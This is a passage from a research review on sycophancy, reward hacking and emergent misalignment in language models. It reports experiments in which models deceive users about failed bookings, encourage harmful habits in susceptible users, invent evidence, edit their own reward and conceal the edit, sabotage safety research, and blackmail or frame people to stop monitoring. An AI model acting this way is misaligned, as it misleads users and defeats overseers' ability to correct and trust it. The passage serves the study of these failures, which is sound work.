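One suspected mistake is a preference for responses that agree with the user. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to match a user's views or seek approval at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons by crowdworkers to look for its origin. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features.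 It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, roughly matching a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but the crowdworkers also favoured truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which had learned from human and AI judgements. They collected 266 misconceptions and generated persuasive responses that agreed with each one. The reward model preferred these to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also chose the truthful response less reliably as the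 misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else's mistaken belief, so they were probably convinced by good writing rather than flattery.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling from an earlier Claude model reduced two of the three types of sycophancy measured, while two types increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training on text and demonstrations must have contributed. The reward model was able to select less sycophantic responses than usual when the researchers inserted a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers.

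Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

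| Who compared the responses | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers acting as users (the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries, in a project on differing values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

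These figures are evidence against the idea that people generally reward flattery. Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right, and the preference varies with who is judging and what the developer asked them to do. But a model can still learn the wrong rule from correct ratings. If most users in the data are right, "always agree" fits nearly all of the ratings, and so does "agree when the user is right". Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often each type of claim appears and rebalancing the data before training.

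### Convincing people who have little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model more convincing without making it correct more often. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competition problem. Both tasks had reliable answers, so the researchers could check people's judgments of the model's work as well as the work itself.

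Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers to questions about stories, with three minutes for each question, and ten programming students evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each. Their judgements were not used to train the models. For the stories, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on earlier human judgements of such arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests available and 0 otherwise. This imitated the students, who usually wrote two or three simple tests to check a program.

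| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and some cited invented statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote, although those tests had played no part in training. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

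The story results have a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that neither reward model was given the story. The code also cut the story so short that about 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The policy could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify one, so sounding convincing was nearly the only way to earn more reward.

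Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both, switched to a newer model that could read it, and let the model reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but no longer gave both the full story, accuracy stayed near chance.

The replication repeated only the version with the general reward model and included no new study with people. Wen and colleagues said the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check long documents. People did approve more wrong answers after this training. But the story experiments show what RLHF does when the judge can't check the facts and the model rarely has them. This is an extreme case of the partial information that Lang and colleagues studied, so the experiments are poor evidence about RLHF in general.

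The programming result is better supported, but it also has problems. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

### Simulated users and their ratings

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its response, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the users' own ratings are the reward.

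Language models rather than people played the users and gave the ratings. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the assistant to make those with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users talked about problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage them because they gave it better ratings when it did.

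Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in this second setting susceptible. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant, and they rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. The other users seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits and give everyone else sound advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not say that the user was gullible.

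Such behaviour is easy to miss. If an assistant harms only 2% of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing no harmful ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original assistant and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. Adding safety data, up to three quarters of the total training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores.

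The experiment shows what this kind of training can do with susceptible users, but not how many real users would give such ratings. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises studies in which real people rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and trusted sycophantic models more, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. Both make milder forms of the effect plausible, but liking agreement is very different from rewarding a model for encouraging drug use.

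Williams and colleagues also let later ratings count towards earlier messages, in conversations of up to 10 steps. Harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with one or two steps, although longer episodes might be expected to favour more elaborate manipulation. Training became unstable, so the effect of longer episodes remains unclear.

### Judges that are language models

Language models can also replace human raters altogether. In the simplest arrangement, a model gives each response one overall score. Alternatively, the developer can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and have the model score each response on each criterion separately.

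A rubric can stop one quality from compensating for another. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and a warm, fluent response fails to mention that they interact dangerously. A judge asked for an overall mark might give it 8 out of 10. With a rubric that gives 6 points for naming the interaction, 3 for advising the user to ask a pharmacist and 1 for tone, the response would get at most 4. The separate scores also let the developer see which criterion the judge got wrong.

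But the rubric protects only the qualities that somebody thought to include, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete proxies. Each criterion is also a proxy. If the judge accepts any mention of an interaction, the model can earn 6 points with a vague sentence saying that medicines sometimes interact.

The wording of the criteria also matters. From a list of 3,602 values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 well-meaning ones likely to lead a judge to reward too much agreement, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained on the suppressing rubrics. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

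This is a small effect in one small model, and the researchers picked the values to produce it, but it shows that a judge can introduce a preference for agreement that no human rater expressed. The researchers compared rubrics only with other rubrics, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a single overall score would have been easier or harder to exploit.

Williams and colleagues used model judges to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a general question about harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale. They also tried training the assistant against the conversations that the judge rejected. No approach was consistently best. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was worse at recognising.

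The judge was better at recognising harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems and politics. But even there, training the assistant only on borderline conversations that the judge had accepted taught it behaviour that the judge would have rejected. Checking each training example is therefore not enough to control how a model generalises.

### Demonstrations and rewards on the same tasks

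Demonstrations avoid some of these problems because they don't reward a model for finding a judge's weaknesses. But they still leave open what the model should do in situations they don't cover, as when Gopher asked "What's 6?". Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared demonstrations with outcome rewards on two tasks, using an 11-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on demonstrations.)

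In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The prompt gave jacks, queens and kings a value of 10 each during training, but values of 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model had to give directions such as "north" during training and "left" in the test. The table shows the model's success rate under the new rules, measured per step for navigation.

| Task under the new rule | Starting model | After more demonstrations | After outcome rewards |
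|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Both types of training used only one rule, so neither distinguished "follow the rule in the prompt" from "treat a king as 10", yet the results differed. This is probably because demonstrations make words such as "north" more probable wherever they occur, while rewards reinforce the model's own attempts, some of which use the rule in the prompt. When several solutions fit the feedback, the type of feedback can thus influence which one a model learns, even if the feedback is correct in both cases.

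This comparison does not fully support the paper's title. The reward-trained model was first trained on demonstrations, which it needed to produce answers in a usable format. It also received messages from the checker and could revise its answer, so the two methods differed in more than the form of the feedback. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) examines the role of the training data and notes that small models trained on demonstrations from a stronger model can sometimes match or beat reinforcement learning.

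Chu and colleagues tested a skill, and a model can apply a new rule correctly whatever its goals are. Wen and colleagues came a little closer to testing goals, because they compared models trained on demonstrations with the same models after further training on a fallible reward. The ability to get wrong answers accepted carried over to new evaluators, so better generalisation is an advantage only if the reward measures the right thing.

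To test directly whether the form of the feedback affects a value such as honesty in the way it affected the card game, researchers could train two copies of a model on conversations in which the user is always right. One copy would learn from demonstrations of good responses, and the other from a reward model trained on comparisons that favour those responses. The researchers would then compare how often each copy agrees with users who are wrong.

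### Pleasing people or writing in a style they like

A model that earns high ratings may have learned to pursue the approval of whoever it is talking to, or it may have learned a style that raters tend to like, such as long, confident and polite answers. Both produce similar scores in training. After training, however, a model that pursues approval could find new ways to get it from new people, whereas a model that learned a fixed style would keep using it even with people who dislike it.

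Several tests could distinguish the two:

| Test | If the model pursues the user's approval | If it has a fixed style |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question as a user with the opposite opinion | The answer changes sides | The answer stays the same |
| Tell the model that the user gives high ratings to blunt criticism | It becomes blunt | It stays polite |
| Include a stranger's opinion that the user does not share | It sides with the user | It ignores both opinions |

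Existing experiments rule out a fixed style as the full explanation. Sharma and colleagues asked five commercial or openly released assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems. The same text received more positive comments when the user claimed to like it and more negative comments when the user claimed to dislike it. Style alone would not cause this, but a habit of repeating opinions from the prompt would. The test with the stranger's opinion could detect such a habit.

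The assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment treated users with the same problem differently depending on their character. This fits the pursuit of approval well, but it also fits a learned association between certain descriptions of users and encouragement. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could introduce gullible users who say that they reward honest advice. An assistant that still encouraged their harmful habits would be following the association even though honest advice would win more approval.

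Evidence on whether deployed models try to please particular users is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models invented claims that called for correction. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the claim increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different persona also increased it, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. Some of the effect thus comes from a social setting in general rather than from who the user is.

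Researchers could also use new raters to test whether style affects a model's ratings. An editor could rewrite the model's responses in plain prose of equal length without changing their claims, and the raters could judge both versions. If the model's advantage disappeared after the rewrite, its ratings had come from style. If the advantage remained, the raters were responding to the content, which might be better or might include invented evidence of the kind Wen and colleagues found.

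Asking the model for its reasons is less reliable. When Williams and colleagues had their trained assistant write out private reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user, and it rarely stated a harmful motive. The researchers had not trained this reasoning directly, yet it shifted to support whatever behaviour had earned high ratings.

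## Experiments on language models whose tests can be cheated

A language model rewarded in training for cheating on a coding test may learn only that trick, or it may also start to behave differently on unrelated tasks. To find out which happens, researchers have trained models on narrow kinds of cheating, using rewards or demonstrations, and then examined their behavior in other situations.

### From flattery to emergent misalignment

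In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from agreeing with users' political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model access, for the first time, to the code that computed its reward. It edited its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of those it also changed tests that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Further training against the milder gaming made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

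Tampering with a reward is still a kind of gaming, but Betley and colleagues found a much wider effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. *Emergent misalignment* means broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

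Insecure code can hurt people, so the model might have generalised from the harm. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used harmless cheating instead. Their dataset, *School of Reward Hacks*, contains over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the stated scoring method on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset also gamed new tasks and preferred graders who knew less. It sometimes wrote about wanting to rule as a dictator or tried to avoid being shut down.

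The effect depends on the model. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained three open models of about 30 billion parameters on this kind of data. They then asked the models unrelated questions under a prompt that requested the cheating. Misaligned answers rose from 12% to 30% in Qwen and hardly changed in Gemma, while OLMo gave none before or after.

### Rewarding hacks in Anthropic's coding environments

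The models in the last two experiments imitated prepared examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether cheating learned through reward has the same effect.

The researchers began with a pretrained model and gave it knowledge of several exploits that each made tests report success without properly checking the program. In one version, the prompt for each task described the exploits. In the other, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents that discussed the exploits, and the prompts didn't mention them. In both versions, they then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks they knew could be exploited.

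The model's misalignment scores rose at the point in training when it learned to hack. The training had not rewarded any other misbehaviour. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer in about half of its responses. When they had it work on the code for their own research into detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. It also cooperated with malicious actors in some other tests.

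MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-style requests. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, using tools over many steps. The training had changed the model's learned goal in chat but left it largely the same in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the training had fixed it.

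Three measures did reduce the broader misalignment. Stopping the model from hacking prevented it, and making the safety training more varied, so that it covered more than chat, also helped. The third measure, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacked in over 99% of attempts, but its misalignment was 75–90% lower.

### What an open replication reproduced

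Outsiders could not check this result directly, because Anthropic's model and training environments are private. In March 2026 a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with public models and tools, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). They used four models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families, with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. They added three exploits to competitive programming problems, trained the models on these problems, and rewarded programs mainly for passing the tests.

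All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the exploits, even though it also said not to use them. When knowledge of the exploits came instead from about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The broader misalignment was much less consistent. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses for every document-trained run in which the model learned to hack, and for three of the most misaligned runs in which the prompt described the exploits. In the monitor test, a model learns that its company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment, and it has information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In the colleague test, a trading assistant can invent a legal violation by a human manager, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role.

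| Model and source of knowledge | Betley and colleagues' questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting the monitor | Framing the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 18% |
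| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% |

Most of the effect comes from the colleague test, where the rate differs greatly between two runs of the same model. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned when it had the same training with the exploits disabled, so some of the 65% may not be due to hacking. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the invented documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their model.

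Stricter grading also partly explains why Golechha and colleagues reported lower rates of misalignment than Anthropic. They found that the original graders often marked confused or evasive answers from small models as misaligned, so they replaced these graders with a stricter one that required clear signs of harmful intent, such as deception or power-seeking. They also dropped two of the six original evaluations, one of which required decoding an encrypted message, which most open models could not do.

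They also penalised models for drifting from their starting point. With a larger penalty, models still hacked, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem, and they seemed less misaligned. They may have memorised the exploit without learning to reason about cheating, or their misalignment may have been harder to detect because they no longer wrote their reasons down. The comparison rests on very few runs, and the researchers do not claim to have established the cause.

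### Conflicting results on asking for the hack

The replication's results differed most clearly from Anthropic's on inoculation prompting. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B six times, each time with different wording about hacking in the prompt. The model learned to hack in every run, soonest when the prompt requested it and latest when the prompt forbade it. But the runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of framing the colleague and disrupting the monitor, the opposite of what one would expect from Anthropic's result.

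This is weak evidence against the technique. Each prompt had only one run, and the two document-trained runs of Olmo 7B in the table differ by 26 percentage points on the colleague test despite using the same prompt. All six runs also included the penalty for drift, which, judging by later runs, might reduce misalignment and so leave less for inoculation to prevent.

A second replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), used a larger model and more runs. It trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described the exploits, and each condition had five runs. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, but models given the same training with an inoculation prompt ended up about as well behaved as models that never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny scored each model on a broad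 automated audit as well as on versions of the monitor and colleague tests, so their result depends less on a single scenario than the earlier replication's did.

The two replications differ in the model, the problems, the penalty and the marking, so it is unclear which of these caused the disagreement. Jose and Stastny's result deserves more weight because they used five runs per condition on a 70-billion-parameter model, while the other replication used one run per condition on a 7-billion-parameter model. Inoculation prompting probably reduces emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning, but perhaps not in every model.

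### The same behaviour with a different meaning

Inoculation prompting provides unusual evidence about learned goals because it doesn't change the feedback. In Anthropic's experiment, the tests and the timing and form of the reward stayed the same, and the model hacked in nearly every attempt whether or not the prompt presented hacking as acceptable. The only planned change was in what the prompt implied about hacking, yet the models behaved very differently afterwards.

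The prompts in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) give the same hack very different meanings. One is a request to hack whenever possible, because this will help the developers find flaws in their environments. Another describes hacks as undesirable and adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such blatant ones. Training that rewards a hack therefore rewards following instructions under the first prompt, but under the second it rewards behaviour that the prompt attributes to dangerous AIs. To predict the difference, the behavioural selection model would need to account for what a language model already associates with hacking.

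The original experiments on insecure code included a similar comparison. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, training on nearly the same code did not seem to cause emergent misalignment.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) studied the technique with demonstrations instead of rewards. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered ordinary requests in English, but still often in capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals.

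They suggest that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model as a whole less. As a simplified example, suppose a model chooses between English and Spanish, and gives Spanish a probability of p. Training on a Spanish answer raises the model's internal score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. Without the extra prompt, p might be 0.02, so the increase is proportional to 0.98. With the prompt, p might be 0.95, so the increase is proportional to only 0.05. The prompt does not mention capital letters, so the score for using them still rises by nearly the full amount.

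Tan and colleagues then applied the technique to insecure code, to the examples from *School of Reward Hacks*, and to a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music, which also causes emergent misalignment. In all three cases, the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but the prompt prevented them from generalising it to a malicious character.

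Africa and Holmes note that Riché and Warncke (2026) attribute part of the effect to the model tying what it learns to an unusual prompt and behaving normally without it. If this were the full explanation, any unusual prompt would work, but when Tan and colleagues replaced a description of insecure code with a similarly worded prompt that left out the errors, the new prompt did not prevent emergent misalignment. In another experiment, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although the prompt doesn't mention any language. A similar attempt with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

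In reinforcement learning, an inoculated model might also stay well behaved partly because training changed it less. A model that hacks readily because it was prompted to has less to learn from the reward, since a GRPO group in which every attempt succeeds contributes nothing to training. Comparing models that training has changed by equal amounts would help separate this effect from that of the prompt's meaning.

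### Inoculating against shortcuts in correct data

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the method independently and tested whether it could stop the hacking itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programs written only to pass one visible test. During training, the prompt asked for code that would pass that test and fail on most other inputs. When later prompted without this instruction, the model hacked less and solved more problems than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four prompts they tried, it solved more problems than before training, so it had apparently learned to write valid code from examples that were all hacks.

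Two of their other experiments concern goal misgeneralisation. In one, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambience was positive, so ambience played the same role as the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun. Training the model with an instruction to rate ambience reviews higher made it rely less on that shortcut once the instruction was removed. In the other, the model was trained to praise users for their solutions to arithmetic problems, which were always correct. Telling the model during training that the user was correct made it less likely to agree later with users who were wrong. A developer who suspects that a reward fits an unintended goal may therefore reduce the problem by naming that goal in the training prompt, without collecting new data.

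To inoculate a model, the developer has to guess the unintended goal and describe it well. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that more strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

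*Countdown-Code*, a 2026 study, tested inoculation on number puzzles with a test that models can rewrite. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters hacked almost every time during training with the inoculation instruction, and almost never after the researchers removed it. Hacking was measured on the same kind of puzzle, so the result does not show how the models would behave in other settings.

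### Misalignment that returns with the right cue

A model that behaves well without the training prompt may still misbehave when it encounters a cue that resembles that prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues after three common remedies: mixing bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

Models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations seemed well behaved. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the prompt asked for the answer in the format of a Python string, which resembles the insecure examples, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% with only 20% insecure code. Models that were later trained on 10,000 good conversations also kept misbehaving when prompts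 contained such cues. Anthropic similarly found that safety training on chat did not remove the misbehaviour in agentic tasks.

After inoculation, the inoculation prompt itself brought misalignment back, as did harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had also found that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could bring out broad misalignment. The effect was smaller, but did not disappear, when a model trained on its own responses or when the examples included reasoning. Reinforcement learning has both features, so the problem may be milder there. Dubiński and colleagues only tested training on examples, so they could not measure whether it is.

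An inoculation prompt is ordinary English, so users can type it too. Africa and Holmes measured how often typing it brought misalignment back in models trained on harmful advice or unpopular tastes. Where the test was informative, models trained with an improved version of inoculation gave misaligned answers 12–32% of the time when the prompt was typed. They then replaced the English prompt with a new token that users cannot type, and removed the token before deployment. The rate dropped to at most 8%, and for one model trained on reckless sports advice it fell from 32% to 0.1%.

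This hides a behaviour but does not delete it. When Africa and Holmes let an attacker use a model's internal parameters to search for a prompt, the attack brought the behaviour back almost fully in Gemma and about half as strongly in OLMo, but failed on Qwen. The new token also did not work against flattery and harassment. These results make it hard to describe an inoculated model as having a single goal, because it has learned to behave one way in most situations and another way when certain cues are present.

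### Beliefs about hacking that do not carry over

If telling a model that hacking is acceptable works, a developer might teach it this in advance instead of repeating it in every prompt. Jose and Stastny tested the idea with about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke favourably of hacking when asked, defended the view in debates, and rated its own hacks more highly than the original model did.

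They then rewarded it for hacking, with no inoculation prompt. The models with the instilled belief became more misaligned than models without it. On a combined score in which higher is worse, their four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance that those four runs would all score higher than the other five would be 1 in 126, or about 0.8%, since there are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine.

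Part of the difference preceded reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the models more likely to disrupt the monitor. Leaving out the monitor test did not change the overall conclusion. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between hacking and misalignment, even though the text argued against that link.

A further experiment showed that documents can sometimes direct how a model generalises. The researchers wrote new documents claiming that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. The original model did not associate the two, and training it to hack without the documents did not change its ethical reasoning much. When it was trained on the documents first, rewarding hacking led it to give many more answers based on consequences. The documents could therefore create a new association but not override an old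 one, at least for one model and with far less text than pretraining used.

Every direct test of the belief came out well, which is worrying for developers because what a model said about hacking, even under pressure, was a poor guide to what it would learn from being rewarded for hacking.

### Correct programs that taught a model to hack

The experiments described so far rewarded hacks or included them in the training examples. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tested whether a model could learn to hack from examples that contained no hacks. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so the only way to pass every test was to write a special case for the wrong one. The prompt encouraged this, and the model did it in 28% of its attempts.

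The researchers kept only honest solutions, using a language model to find the hacks and checking its work by hand. This left 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning and a correct program. They trained the model on these examples without the prompt that had encouraged hacking. It then hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they trained it on honest solutions and kept the original prompt, hacking decreased.

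The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the programs. It mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In some examples, the model considered adding a special case but then wrote an honest program. Training without the encouraging prompt taught the model to think about the tests this way without being asked, and on new problems this thinking sometimes led to a hack.

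Training on the same examples made GPT-4o hack more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. This makes it unlikely that the examples carried a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. Readers of the study proposed training on the programs without the reasoning, which would test the explanation directly. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it.

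This result is the opposite of inoculation. Inoculation makes the training prompt more permissive than the prompt the model will see later, so the bad behaviour seems to come from the prompt. Here the training prompt was more innocent than the one that had produced the examples, so the suspicious reasoning seemed to come from the model. A related method, recontextualisation, deliberately changes the prompt between generation and training. As Africa and Holmes describe it, developers generate answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and then train on them under prompts that permit it.

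The experiment shows that even a perfect check of the output does not control everything that training reinforces. If a model reasons about how to fool the tests but then writes an honest program, an outcome reward reinforces that reasoning too, just as it reinforced faulty arithmetic in Uesato and colleagues' experiment. Scoring the reasoning as well would give feedback on these thoughts, but it could also teach the model to stop writing them down.

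Azarbal and colleagues show that swapping prompts can lead a model to hack, but they say this is almost certainly not why current models do. Turner sees the result as support for his argument that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A commenter replied that the experiment shows only that training on a piece of written reasoning makes that text more likely, which might happen through different internal computations from the ones that first produced it.

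### Planted exploits and small models

Most of these experiments made hacking easier than it would normally be. Anthropic described the exploits to its model, Golechha and colleagues added exploits to their environments, and Jose and Stastny used tests that no program could pass without cheating. The models may therefore have inferred from the set-up that they were meant to cheat, and a model that found a loophole by itself might generalise differently.

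Real training environments have loopholes that nobody planted. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how the developers of a multi-agent system audited their environments before training and still had to keep repairing them as their agents became more capable. They merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments. Some fixes were for broken tasks, but several widely used environments had leaked answers or the names of hidden tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that found published repairs for the software faults they were supposed to fix. Its developers had a separate agent search for exploits, and they closed the exploits until that agent could no longer find any. Released models also cheat on coding tests, so the behaviour is not limited to the laboratory.

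A model could also realistically know about exploits before training begins, since pretraining data includes articles, papers and blog posts about reward hacking. But 70,000 documents on the subject are much heavier exposure, and the documents alone made some models more misaligned. The best reply to this concern comes from the experiments with exploits disabled, in which Jose and Stastny's models had the same problems and training but no loopholes, and did not become misaligned in the way the hacking models did.

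These experiments leave open whether loopholes that a model finds for itself cause the same broad misalignment. A model that discovers a leaked answer may treat it as a legitimate source, whereas one that has read a description of the exploit identifies using it as cheating. If the meaning of a hack shapes what a model learns from it, as the inoculation experiments suggest, accidental loopholes could be less dangerous than planted ones, at least until models identify them as cheating too.

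Golechha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for their weak results that relate to model size. Small models may not associate hacking with wrongdoing as strongly as Claude does, and they may have a weaker sense of being a particular assistant whose character their actions reveal. The researchers also point out that a model facing only three exploits can memorise them, while a wide variety of exploits might favour a general habit of looking for ways to cheat. If these explanations are right, larger models trained on more varied tasks would show more emergent misalignment. However, their own results do not show a simple trend with size. Olmo 32B was more misaligned than Olmo 7B when the prompt described the exploits, but less misaligned when the models learned about the exploits from documents. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model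 they tested, learned to hack and became less misaligned than before.

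## Observations from production training and deployed systems

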